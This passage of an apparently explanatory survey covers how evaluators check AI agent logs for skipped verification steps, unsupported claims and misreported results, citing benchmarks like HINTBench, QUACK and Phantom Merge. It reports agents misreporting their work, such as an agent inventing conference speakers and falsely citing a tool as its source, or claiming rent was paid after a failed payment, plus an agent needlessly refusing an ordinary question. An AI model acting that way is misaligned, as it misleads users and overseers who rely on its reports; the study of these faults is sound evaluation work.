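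A gate is also limited to refusing calls. It can block a refund that comes before a status check, but it cannot make the agent read the refund record afterwards. Huang gives the example of a rule that requires a diagnostic after every repair. If the agent skips the diagnostic, a gate has no call to refuse, but an assessor can find the violation in the finished log.

Huang applied several methods to 456 telecom runs. The benchmark's own scoring marked 231 as failures. A program that checked the log against written rules found possible problems in 160 runs that the benchmark had passed, bringing the total flagged to 391. A simplified support check added 10 more, and a monitor trained to predict failures added 6. Huang does not treat the remaining 49 runs as evidence of compliance, because the methods may have missed something or the rules may be incomplete.

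### A gate on unverified writes

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate on the customer-service tasks of a simulated bank. The bank requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before it changes anything. The paper's PreconditionGateAgent is an ordinary agent with added software that intercepts any write requested before a successful call to the verification tool and tells the agent to verify first.

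They compared it with an ordinary agent and with an agent that a program led through fixed phases, such as verification followed by execution. All three used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro and had the relevant bank documents in their prompts.

| Agent | Tasks | Tasks with a write before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 93 | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
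| Agent with fixed phases | 90 | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| PreconditionGateAgent | 96 | 0.0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

With the gate, none of the 467 writes came before verification. The ordinary agent's 4.3% is a share of tasks, not writes, so the fair comparison is 4 of 93 tasks without the gate against 0 of 96 with it. The gate did no visible harm to task success, as the difference is well within chance. But the cost per task more than doubled, which Lim and colleagues attribute to longer runs.

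The agent with fixed phases also had a verification rule, but that rule controlled when the agent could enter the execution phase. If the program got the phase wrong, a write could go through without verification. The PreconditionGateAgent attaches the rule to the write itself, so the rule doesn't depend on the phase. This works only if every write passes through the gate. If the gate covers only the refund tool, a shell command that runs a payment script could avoid it. The gate also treats a successful call to the verification tool as proof of identity, so an impostor could pass if that tool accepted a call without comparing the customer's details with the bank's records.

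The result of 0 in 467 mainly confirms that the gate worked, because the software would have stopped any early write that it recognised. A model that always verified first and one that tried to skip verification in every task would both score 0, so the result is not evidence that the model has a habit of checking. The number of writes that the gate intercepted would distinguish the two models. In Huang's notation, the gate guarantees something about executed calls (Exec), while a habit shows in the proposed calls (Prop).

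The choice of model also limits what the experiment can show. DeepSeek-v4-Pro broke the rule in few tasks even without a gate, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 41.7% of tasks under the same conditions. A gate would have refused Haiku's actions far more often, and having to recover from those refusals might have changed its task success.

Without a gate, how often the model writes before verification also depends on the simulated customer. Lim and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-Flash did so in 32.0% of tasks with one simulated customer and in 10.4% with another. They explain that the customer affects how soon the conversation reaches a write and whether the agent has the identifying details by then.

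To measure the model's own tendency to check, an evaluator can apply the same rule in a test environment and record violations without blocking them. If the gate that blocks violations has to stay on, the first write the agent proposes in each run is the best evidence, as long as the log includes blocked calls. After a blocked call returns an instruction to verify, a later check may only show that the agent follows that instruction.

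## How is an answer compared with what the agent saw?

The rules for writes examine one call at a time. An answer is harder to check because one message can make several claims, and the agent may have evidence for some of them but not for others. An evaluator can compare an answer with the trajectory in three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. For each claim, collect the observations that the model had received before it wrote the claim.
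3. Label the claim "supported" if those observations establish it, "contradicted" if they conflict with it, and "unsupported" if they do neither.

Suppose the agent in run A had written, "The parcel arrived on Tuesday, and I have refunded 35 dollars to your card." The return status was "received", with no date, and the refund tool reported a payment of 35 dollars without naming a card. Of the four claims in the message, the arrival and the amount are supported, but the day and the card are not. An evaluator who splits the message into only two claims, "the parcel arrived on Tuesday" and "I refunded 35 dollars to your card", would have to label both unsupported. The share of supported claims would fall from 50% to zero, although the message and the evidence are the same.

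In the original four runs, the agent makes the simpler claim that the parcel has arrived.

| Run | What the agent had read | Label | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Return status: "received" | Supported | Yes |
| B | Nothing | Unsupported | Yes |
| C | Return status: "not received" | Contradicted | No |
| D | Order record, silent on the return | Unsupported | Yes |

Run B's claim is unsupported but true. A claim can also be supported but false, as it would be if the status were "received" because a warehouse worker had scanned the wrong parcel. An evaluator can judge support from a complete log alone, but judging truth requires knowing the state of the environment at the time, which may be impossible to recover on a live system.

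### An answer that cited the wrong tool

*Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026), by an engineer at the monitoring company Sentry, describes an agent that helped visitors plan their conference schedules. The engineer asked it, "Who are some famous speakers?" The software sent the question down a path with only one data tool, getTracks, which returned the identifier, name, colour and description of each conference track but no speakers.

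The agent answered that Sam Altman and Jensen Huang would be on the main stage. It also named a founder of Stability AI who, according to the engineer, does not exist. When the engineer asked where it had found Altman's name, the agent replied that getTracks returned the speakers for each session.

A test that requires a tool call before the answer would pass this run, because the trace shows that the agent used getTracks. A stricter test compares names: code or a model extracts the people named in the answer and searches for them in the getTracks result. None of them appear there, so the run fails this test and the claims about the speakers are unsupported. The logged result also contradicts the agent's later claim about its source, because it has no field for speakers. Evaluators should open the call an agent cites before accepting its account of where a fact came from.

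Sentry proposes a slightly different test, in which every person named in the answer must appear in either the tool's output or the app's table of speakers. Both versions would have caught this answer, since the table did not contain the names either. But if Altman had been in the table, the proposed test would have accepted his name as a correct guess, as in run B, even though the agent had never read the table. Searching the table helps find invented speakers, while searching the tool's output alone tests whether the agent had evidence. Neither search checks what the answer says about a person, so an agent could put a real speaker on the wrong stage and still pass.

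The agent could not look up speakers on the path it was given, so it should have said it could not find them. The engineer corrected the routing, told the agent not to name speakers that no tool had returned, and added the test.

### Unopened records and misreported results

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find dangerous mistakes in the trajectories of agents that nobody has attacked or misled. It distinguishes an agent that never checked its environment from one that checked but reported something different from what it saw. One of its five fault types, the factual-constraint fault, covers judgments about external facts that lack sufficient evidence, contradict the evidence or misread it.

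The benchmark treats claims without evidence and contradictions as different subtypes of factual fault. In its example of a claim without evidence, a user asks whether this month's rent has been paid, and the agent says yes without opening bank records, payment records or receipts. In its example of a contradiction, a tool returns a hotel price of $120 and the agent reports $90.

In a third case, the user asks the agent to pay the rent, the payment tool returns a failure, and the agent says that the rent has been paid. Wang, Hou and colleagues label this differently, as a state fault, because the agent has misreported the result of its own action. The agent's answer could be identical to the one in the first rent case, so an evaluator can tell only from the trajectory whether the agent ignored a result or never sought one.

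One step can contain both faults. In another of the benchmark's trajectories, an address lookup for a Miami hotel times out. The agent then claims to have retrieved all the addresses and invents one for that hotel. The annotators gave the step a single label, "factual", for the invented address. Labelling each claim separately would also have recorded the false claim that the lookup had worked.

Most of HINTBench's 596 trajectories are synthetic. A model wrote them from 30 descriptions of environments such as banking and travel booking, and inserted one to three faults into each risky one. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidates, and only those that all three accepted could enter the benchmark, so it leaves out the cases on which they disagreed. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because most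 of the trajectories are synthetic, the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often real agents make unsupported claims.

Unsupported claims seem hard to find. When asked to locate the faulty steps, GPT-5.5 missed 62.2% of the factual faults and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 63.7%, even though an answer within three steps of the fault counted as a match. They missed only 28.0% and 24.8%, respectively, of the cases in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. An unauthorised booking is visible in the call itself, but an unsupported claim may look ordinary until someone searches the earlier observations for its source.

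The same two models, along with five other general-purpose models, did better on a small set of runs that the researchers reconstructed from audits of office agents. All seven models judged all six runs with a factual fault to be unsafe. But the task required only a verdict on the whole run, so a model could be right without finding the unsupported claim.

### Extracting claims with a model and checking them with code

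Code can make the comparison when the environment records everything that happens. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game whose engine logs every position and event. Six agents move between ten rooms. Five are crew members, and the sixth is secretly an impostor who can kill them. Each agent sees only the room it is in. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the agents describe where they have been and whom they saw, then vote on whom to eject.

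GPT-5.5 extracts the claims from each statement. A claim can be about a player's location or route, a sighting, an activity, a suspicion or a defence of another player. Code then converts phrases such as "this round" into a range of time steps and compares the claim with the log. In one game, a crew member says it saw Diana alive in the security room and watched her leave. The log shows she was already dead, so the code marks the sighting false. If the log cannot settle a claim, the code marks it unverifiable and leaves it out of the rates.

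In 270 games played by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, 15.1% of the crew's verifiable claims about locations and sightings were false. This figure doesn't count unsupported claims that happened to be true. A location claim passes if the named player was in the room at the time, so a lucky guess about someone the speaker never saw would pass.

Yuan and colleagues measure separately whether the accused player was the impostor and what basis the accuser had. In 45.0% of accusations the accuser had some first-hand basis, and in 43.4% another player had already named the target in the same meeting. The remaining 11.5% had neither and counted as unsupported. The first category is broad, since having seen the target can be enough. As with the order record in run D, an observation of the right player may be irrelevant to the accusation. The true share of accusations without adequate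 evidence could therefore be higher than 11.5%.

The human checks of this method look excellent. In a sample of 200 claims, both the extraction and the verdict were correct for 199. In 20 statements in which a person listed every claim, the extractor found 220 of 223. But Yuan and colleagues also replaced the extractor with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran the same code on the same 30 games:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 as extractor | Claude Opus 4.7 as extractor |
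|---|---|---|
| Claims per game | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| False location and sighting claims | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Unsupported accusations | 10.9% | 9.5% |

When Claude extracted the claims from the same statements instead of GPT-5.5, the rate of false location and sighting claims rose by 9 percentage points, while the rate of unsupported accusations hardly changed. Claude may have found false claims that GPT-5.5 missed, split statements into smaller claims, or misread some of them, and the totals are not enough to tell which. The increase is larger than the differences between the models playing as crew, whose rates ranged from 11.5% to 17.3% when GPT-5.5 was the extractor for all of them. Evaluators should therefore use the same extractor when they compare agents, and should be cautious about treating any single rate as a property of the agent.

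### Following a claim through a long run

In a research task that takes hours of searching, an agent may make an unsupported claim long before it gives its answer. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 research tasks and studied the resulting 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into spans, which are stretches of work with one local aim, such as a search or a comparison of candidates. Two language models flagged spans with possible errors, and human experts checked the flagged spans against the full trajectory.

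One definition counts a span as an error if it introduces, relies on or repeats a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the path to the answer. A failed search or a tentative guess alone is not an error. Research agents try many ideas and abandon most of them, so an evaluator who labelled every guess "unsupported" would make it hard to find the few that the agent later treated as facts.

One task asked for the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent delegated the search to a sub-agent, which reported that Alexis Peri had given seven such talks. The trajectory contains no tool calls by the sub-agent, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The experts marked the sub-agent's report as the first error. The main agent then adopted the claim and added others about Peri's education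 and the essay's acknowledgements, presenting them all as confirmed. The experts also marked this passage and the final report, which repeated the claims. The title was correct, so outcome evaluation would have passed the run.

The main agent did see seven talks mentioned in the sub-agent's report. But if any report counts as support, a claim becomes supported as soon as one agent passes it to another. To avoid this, the evaluator has to trace the claim back to a file, web page or other source outside the agents. If the log may have omitted the sub-agent's calls, the verdict should be "unknown".

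The experts found at least one such error span in 36.9% of trajectories with a correct final answer and in 97.3% of those that failed. The errors include miscalculations and misread requirements, so the first figure is not a rate of unsupported claims. Only 2.9% of search spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of the spans in which an agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the answer. Part of this difference arises because failed searches don't count as errors. Evaluators still have reason to focus on the steps where an agent commits to a conclusion.

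Wang, Feng and colleagues also built DRIFT, a set of prompts that divides the audit between several model calls. The first call lists the important claims and notes where each one first appears, where the agent starts to rely on it and which later spans reuse it. Another call compares each claim with the evidence in the trajectory and labels the support direct, weak, missing or conflicting. "Weak" means that related evidence exists but a decisive link is partial or unchecked. Further calls examine the doubtful claims and trace which spans depend on them.

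On a test set of 1,000 trajectories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 54.9 with DRIFT and 21.9 when it read each trajectory once. F1 combines the share of marked spans that are errors with the share of errors that the model marked. Finding the first error was much harder, and DRIFT identified that span in at most 24.1% of all trajectories and 12.0% of the harder ones. DRIFT can give a reviewer a list of suspicious spans, but the reviewer will usually still have to find where the problem began.

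### Inferences from several observations

Some claims follow from several observations together but not from any single one. Suppose the return record lists Z7 as the tracking number of the parcel for order 4821, and the carrier's page shows that the warehouse signed for parcel Z7. The agent could then conclude that the parcel for order 4821 has arrived. A program that compares the claim with one observation at a time would label it unsupported, because the return record doesn't mention an arrival and the carrier's page doesn't mention the order.

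Yuan and colleagues give an example of this problem. A crew member who has seen nobody names Bob as the most suspicious player, citing "route and timing". The code counts this as an unsupported accusation because the speaker had not seen Bob and nobody had accused him earlier in the meeting. But the speaker may have compared the routes that other players described, which would be an inference from evidence, though perhaps a poor one.

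A model judge can combine observations, but it can also fill a gap in the evidence from its own knowledge and so accept a guess. To guard against this, evaluators can require the judge to list the observations it used and explain how the claim follows from them. They can then see whether the claim is stronger than the evidence. For example, if the agent knows only that the customer posted the parcel a week ago and that most parcels take five days, the evidence supports "the parcel has probably arrived" but not "the parcel has arrived".

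### Claims that something does not exist

An observation supports a claim that something is absent only if the observation would have revealed it had it been there. If an agent lists the folder `returns` and does not see `4821.json`, it can say that the folder has no file of that name, but not that the shop has no record of the return, because the record might be in an archive or under another name. A search supports even less if it stopped with a permission error or the software cut its output short. In the Sentry case, the result of getTracks would have supported the claim that the list of tracks names no speakers, but not that the conference has no famous ones.

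A research agent in the study by Wang, Feng and colleagues was asked which fruits in Janet Fish's painting *Embroidery from Uzbekistan* had also been on an ocean liner's breakfast menu. The agent found a partial description of the painting that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, and mistakenly treated it as a complete list. It later searched for the arrangement of pears and bananas in the painting, but still concluded that there were no bananas and that the question must be mistaken. The correct answer was pears and bananas.

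When an agent claims that something is absent, the evaluator has to check what the agent searched, whether the search finished and whether the source was complete. Comparing the wording of the claim with the observation doesn't help, because an item may be missing from a list either because it doesn't exist or because the list is incomplete.

### The right fact about the wrong thing

Suppose an agent handles two returns in one conversation. It reads that the parcel for order 4812 is "received" and that the parcel for order 4821 is still in transit, then tells the customer that the parcel for 4821 has arrived. A search for "received" in the trajectory would find a match, but the match refers to order 4812.

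Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, study errors of this kind. They call the thing that the agent finally chooses or describes the anchor, and they look for claims about it that its own evidence doesn't support. A phantom merge occurs in at least one of three ways:

- The claim is true of another item that the agent looked at, as with the two orders.
- The agent turns the user's requirement into a fact. For example, a user asks for a waterproof jacket, and the agent calls its choice waterproof although the product page doesn't mention it.
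- Neither of these applies, but the claim contradicts a value that the agent observed for the anchor.

A claim that has no identifiable source and contradicts nothing the agent observed about the anchor is counted separately, as a "pure hallucination". The second kind of phantom merge also shows that the user's messages are evidence of what the user wants, but not of what a product is like.

Zhu and colleagues tested four open models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ³-bench. All four are well behind the current frontier. The share of trajectories with at least one phantom merge ranged from 0.4% for Gemma on retail to 54.1% for Qwen on telecom, too wide a range for an average to be informative. They also tested shopping tasks, but they had enriched that set with phantom merges, so its rates don't show how often phantom merges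 occur naturally.

Of the airline trajectories in which Mixtral completed the task, 32.0% still contained a phantom merge. An agent can change a booking correctly and then give the customer a detail that it never found for that booking.

To catch such errors from a log, the evaluator has to record each claim as a thing, a property and a value, and require one observation, or a chain of them, that connects all three. Zhu and colleagues also tried a detector that reads the model's internal state just before it writes the value. On 274 shopping claims, the detector had a 96.2% chance of ranking a randomly chosen phantom merge as riskier than a correct claim, about 13 percentage points better than the best outside method they compared it with. But the detector needs access to the model's internals, which an evaluator with only a closed model's log does not have.

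## When should a missing check count as a fault?

The rules described so far count a missing check as a fault even when the agent was very likely to be right. An obvious objection is that this rewards needless tool calls. An agent would lose no marks for reading every record three times, but could lose marks for naming Canberra as the capital of Australia without looking it up.

Checking everything can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that act on facts stored in earlier sessions, such as a delivery address. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, agents that never rechecked these facts completed 35.5% of tasks, and agents that rechecked all of them before each change completed 11.0%. Full rechecking cut the share of cases with a harmful action from 19.0% to 6.3%, but it let through only 54.7%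 of safe actions. But in ToolSandbox, another simulated environment, rechecking everything raised task success from 68.2% to 74.6%.

Constant checking can be expensive even when it does no harm. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks. When a verifier scored five candidate actions at every step, the agent solved 76.0%, at 2.32 times the cost.

### The value of a check

Decision theory offers a way to separate useful checks from needless ones. The value of information, which *Value of Information* (2026) credits to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), measures how much a piece of information improves a decision. For a check, it is

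V = L₀ − L₁ − c

L₀ is the expected loss of the best choice without the check. L₁ is the expected loss if the agent sees the result and then makes the best choice, averaged over the possible results. The loss from running the check, c, includes fees and delay. If the agent has a limited number of steps, c also includes the step used for the check. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) notes that a probe of the environment does not directly advance the task. Under this criterion, a missing check is a fault if V is positive.

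Suppose that a wrong refund loses the shop $100, wrongly withholding one loses $20, and reading the return status costs 5 cents and always gives the right answer. If the probability that the parcel has arrived is 0.9, refunding without checking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = $10, and withholding the refund has an expected loss of 0.9 × 20 = $18. Refunding is therefore the better choice without a check, and L₀ is $10. A perfect check reduces the expected loss to zero, so V is $10 minus the 5-cent cost of checking, or $9.95. The agent in run B should have checked, even though the parcel had arrived.

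If the probability is 0.9999, refunding without checking has an expected loss of 1 cent, and V is −4 cents. Over 10,000 such refunds, checking every time would cost $500 and prevent about one wrong $100 refund.

The evaluator rarely needs a precise probability. With these losses, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of arrival is between 0.0025 and 0.9995. The objection is therefore weak for quick reads before a payment. It is stronger for questions like the one about Canberra, where a capable model is almost certain to be right and a mistake usually does little harm.

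### Irreversible actions, unreliable checks and overconfident agents

The table shows how the value of a check changes with the stakes and the check's reliability. A check that is "90% right" reports the true status nine times out of ten, whether or not the parcel has arrived. A wrongly withheld refund still loses $20, and the check still costs 5 cents.

| Probability of arrival | Loss from a wrong refund | Check | L₀ | L₁ | V |
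|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $100 | Perfect | $1.00 | $0 | $0.95 |
| 0.99 | $2 | Perfect | $0.02 | $0 | −$0.03 |
| 0.9 | $100 | 90% right | $10.00 | $2.80 | $7.15 |
| 0.9 | $100 | 60% right | $10.00 | $10.00 | −$0.05 |
| 0.9 | $2,000 | 90% right | $18.00 | $18.00 | −$0.05 |

The $2 loss represents a refund the shop can easily reverse. At a probability of 0.99, the check is worth making if the money is gone for good but not if the shop can recover it for $2. A reversible action may also reveal the mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts the information an agent gains from a user's correction as part of the value of acting. The agent gains that information only if someone notices the error and reports it, and a customer who receives an undeserved refund may not.

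A check that is right 60% of the time has no value here because the agent should issue the refund whatever the result. A reading of "not received" lowers the probability of arrival from 0.9 to about 0.86, but refunding still has the lower expected loss. With these losses, a check can change the decision only if it is right more than about 64% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that an observation doesn't lower the average loss of an action the agent will take anyway.

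When a wrong refund loses $2,000, the 90% check is worthless for the opposite reason. Even a reading of "received" would not justify the refund, because it leaves about a 1.2% chance that the parcel has not arrived. Refunding would then have an expected loss of about $24, compared with just under $20 for withholding. The agent should withhold the refund without making this check, and look for a better source or ask a person. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, as the stakes rise, the best decision can move from acting without a check to checking first, and then to declining without a check. An evaluator who penalises every missing check would wrongly mark down an agent that declined for this reason.

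They also built a program that estimates the value of information to decide whether to check. When they raised only the loss from a mistake, it checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. Its rate of harmful actions in the high-loss cases was 0%, compared with 64.2% for a version that ignored the size of the loss. In ToolSandbox, the program reduced the cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information, and neither allowed a harmful action in the cases scored. But the program approved an action in only 44.2% of those cases, so some of its safety came from not acting.

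An overconfident agent will skip valuable checks. If it puts the probability that the parcel has arrived at 0.9999 when the true probability is 0.9, it expects to lose 1 cent by refunding without checking, but the real expected loss is $10. The evaluator should therefore estimate the probability from the outcomes of similar cases rather than from the agent's stated confidence.

Models' stated confidence can be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to review code changes written by the same model and estimate the chance that each change was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of the changes were correct, Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when 22% were, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% when 27% were. All three models now have successors, and these estimates concern whole programming tasks, which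 are harder to judge than a single fact.

The same problem affects questions that a model might answer from memory. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, model the cost of a lookup as a discount γ on the reward for a correct answer. The agent should look the answer up if

γ × p(correct after lookup) ≥ p(correct from memory)

Suppose a correct answer after a lookup is worth 0.9 times as much as one from memory (γ = 0.9), and the agent has an 80% chance of being right after a lookup. The agent should then look it up unless its chance of being right from memory is above 72% (0.9 × 80%). To apply this rule, the agent needs to know its chance of being right from memory. In one test on obscure facts, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the stated confidence using past results reduced the gap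 to 0.029.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that checking noisy sources such as web search systematically makes agents overconfident. An agent may treat a check that is right 60% of the time as if it were perfect, so the evaluator should not assume that a check always improves the decision.

### How much checking is unnecessary?

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) examined the steps in mathematical reasoning where models recheck an earlier result. About 85–95% of these rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. Yet when the researchers suppressed every recheck they detected, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. When they suppressed only the rechecks that past cases suggested were unnecessary, average accuracy stayed within one point of the original and the reasoning was about 8–9% shorter.

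These rechecks repeat a model's own calculations and involve no tool calls, so we can't use the figures to estimate how many tool calls are unnecessary. The figures do show why a check isn't necessarily wasteful just because it usually confirms what the agent expected. At a probability of 0.9, the refund check also confirms the agent's expectation nine times out of ten, and it is still worth $9.95.

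Research on tool calls usually starts from what the model can do without tools. *SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as excessive reliance on tools when the model could have completed the task from its own knowledge. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to school-level maths problems. It defines a problem as simple for a model if the model answered correctly in at least half of its attempts without tools. When tools were available, models made an average of 0.93 calls on each simple problem.

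Tools also seemed to hurt on simple problems. With tools, the average accuracy of six leading models fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on these problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the others. The way the problems were sorted may explain part of both changes. Some problems probably counted as simple only because the model had been lucky, and its accuracy on those would tend to fall on a second try even without tools.

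Zeng and colleagues attribute the overuse partly to models misjudging what they know and partly to training that rewards only correct final answers and so does not penalize extra calls. When they added a reward for efficiency, unnecessary calls fell by 66.7% in a small model and 60.7% in a larger one without reducing accuracy.

Telling a model to make fewer calls can suppress the useful ones. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models easy tasks that they could mostly do without tools and hard ones that they almost never could. By default, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When a prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks, and 42.4 on hard ones, for each reduction of one call per task. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy with the same prompt, so the effect varies between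 models.

For longer tasks, researchers have looked for tool calls that could be removed from a finished run. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs of two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need several tools. They found at least one removable call in 82.8% of the runs, and judged that 68.0% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. They counted repeat checks of confirmed results and aimless searches as removable.

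These figures rely on hindsight. A search that found nothing may look unnecessary afterwards, but the agent could not have known that beforehand. The value of information depends on what the agent knew before the call, and in a controlled test, code can calculate that value. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) does this for questions that agents ask people, by computing how much worse a plan could become if a hidden fact stayed unknown. The benchmark also includes facts that don't affect the plan, so evaluators know in advance that questions about them are unnecessary.

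When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, which favours fewer calls, it drifted towards making no calls. Their own method also penalised the model for evidence it failed to gather, and the model kept calling tools. An evaluator who only counts calls has a similar problem, since run B, which made only the refund call, would look like the most efficient of the four runs.

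Agents can also fail to use what they know. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on general-knowledge questions that needed no tool. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool present, but 63.5% when they had a related tool that could not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. In one trial with a weather tool, it was asked to identify an anemometer, which measures wind speed, and replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were almost unaffected. Evaluators therefore need to score the answer as well as the decision to call a tool.

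### Exemptions from the rule

Evaluators can't work out the value of every possible check in every run, but they can exempt cases where a check's value is likely to be zero or negative.

An agent can skip a check when the prompt already states the fact, but this should depend on who supplied the fact. If a shop's instructions to the agent state that every parcel in a batch has arrived, the agent doesn't need to read each return status. The agent can take a customer's word for which order they want to return, but not for whether the parcel has arrived, because the customer gains from the refund.

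A missing check is not a fault if the agent has already read the fact, the fact cannot have changed since, and the text is still in the agent's context. For example, an agent that has read a closed invoice need not read it again a few steps later. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) applies this idea to shopping agents by counting a repeated call as redundant if the state has not changed in between. Its scoring is lenient towards extra reads but makes no allowance for extra changes to the cart.

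A model may be wrong about a fact it learned in training, even one that cannot change, such as a date in history. The evaluator can therefore ask the model the question several times without tools and excuse a missing check only if the model is reliably right. This exemption never covers facts the model could not have learned in training, such as the status of order 4821.

If an agent says openly that it didn't check, the missing check should not count against its honesty. "I haven't looked up the return, but parcels usually arrive within a week" does not mislead the customer about the evidence. The answer may still fail the task, since the shop told the agent to say whether the parcel had arrived, so the evaluator should score honesty and completion separately. This exemption applies only to claims, because if the agent pays a wrong refund, the shop loses $100 whether or not the agent admits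 that it didn't check.

### Checks required by policy

An organisation may require a check even when its estimated value is negative, as with the identity check at the simulated bank. If almost all callers are genuine, most of those checks will confirm what the agent already believed.

One reason for such a rule is that the agent's behaviour can change the probability. If an agent skips verification for callers who sound genuine, impostors can learn to sound genuine, and past cases will no longer be a good guide to the risk. The loss may also fall on the account holder, who has no say in the agent's estimate of it. A fixed rule doesn't rely on the agent's confidence, and it leaves a record the bank can audit.

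The evaluator then needs to know the policy as well as the task. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's shopping tests, the judge that scores clarifying questions is given the agent's instructions and treats any question they require as compliant, even one that would otherwise seem unnecessary. Likewise, an agent that skips a required identity check commits a fault even if the caller is genuine. If the run otherwise succeeds, it counts as a corrupt success.

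Evaluators should report these breaches separately from missing checks that had a positive value, because the remedies may differ. If a required check regularly takes more effort than it saves, the organisation may want to change the policy. The agent has no authority to waive the check until the policy changes.

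## How well do model judges notice a skipped check?

If a policy names a required check, code can often find a breach by testing whether the agent made the required call before the one that depends on it. Code is less useful when an agent can establish the same fact in many ways, or when the criterion concerns meaning, such as whether a reply promises something that no tool returned. In those cases, evaluators often use a model judge. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Final Answer* that writing out every valid path as a reference would be prohibitively expensive.

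A judge's prompt usually contains the task, the criterion and the trajectory, and sometimes a reference answer or path. The judge returns a verdict, often with its reasoning, the number of the first faulty step, the type of fault and a confidence level. Prompts differ in how much of the trajectory they include and in their instructions on what to look for, and both affect whether the judge notices a skipped check.

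### A support desk with known faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated support desk much like the shop in the refund example. The agent has seven tools for looking up a customer, an order or an item's refund policy, checking eligibility, issuing a refund, escalating the case and replying to the customer. A written procedure requires the agent to confirm eligibility before issuing a refund, but the refund tool doesn't enforce this.

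A fixed script produces a correct list of calls for each case. To create a fault, a program edits the list at one step and replays it in a fresh copy of the environment, which supplies the observations. A fault is "loud" if it changes the refund or escalation and "silent" if it doesn't. For a skipped check, the program deletes the eligibility call and refunds the full order total. This fault is silent if the customer was due a full refund, but loud if the shop charges a restocking fee, because the agent then refunds too much. The test set has 100 clean runs, 175 with silent faults and 125 with loud ones.

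This method labels the faulty step with certainty and without human annotators, because the program itself changed that step. Each faulty run is also paired with the correct run from which the program made it.

Mohammadi used one model, Qwen2.5-14B, as two judges. The reply-only judge received the request and the agent's final reply, and instructions to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. The step judge received the whole trajectory and instructions to check each step against the procedure. In the table, "difference" is the share of faulty runs the judge flagged minus the share of their clean twins it flagged, in percentage points.

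| Fault (50 runs each) | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: difference | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check skipped | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Wrong amount refunded | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Policy requested for an invented item | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Order read again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
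| Agent stops early | Yes | 100% | 66 | 96% | 96 |
| Invented promise in the reply | Yes | 50% | 16 | 18% | 18 |
| None (100 clean runs) | – | 33% | – | 0% | – |

The reply-only judge didn't detect any of the skipped eligibility checks, because deleting the check leaves the reply unchanged and the judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean twin. It flagged 74% of the runs with a skipped check, but it gave both runs the same verdict in all 34 pairs where it judged both. The 74% reflects how often it objected to replies about refunds. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee. Google's judge, which also read only final answers, marked runs as failures when they had met the criteria.

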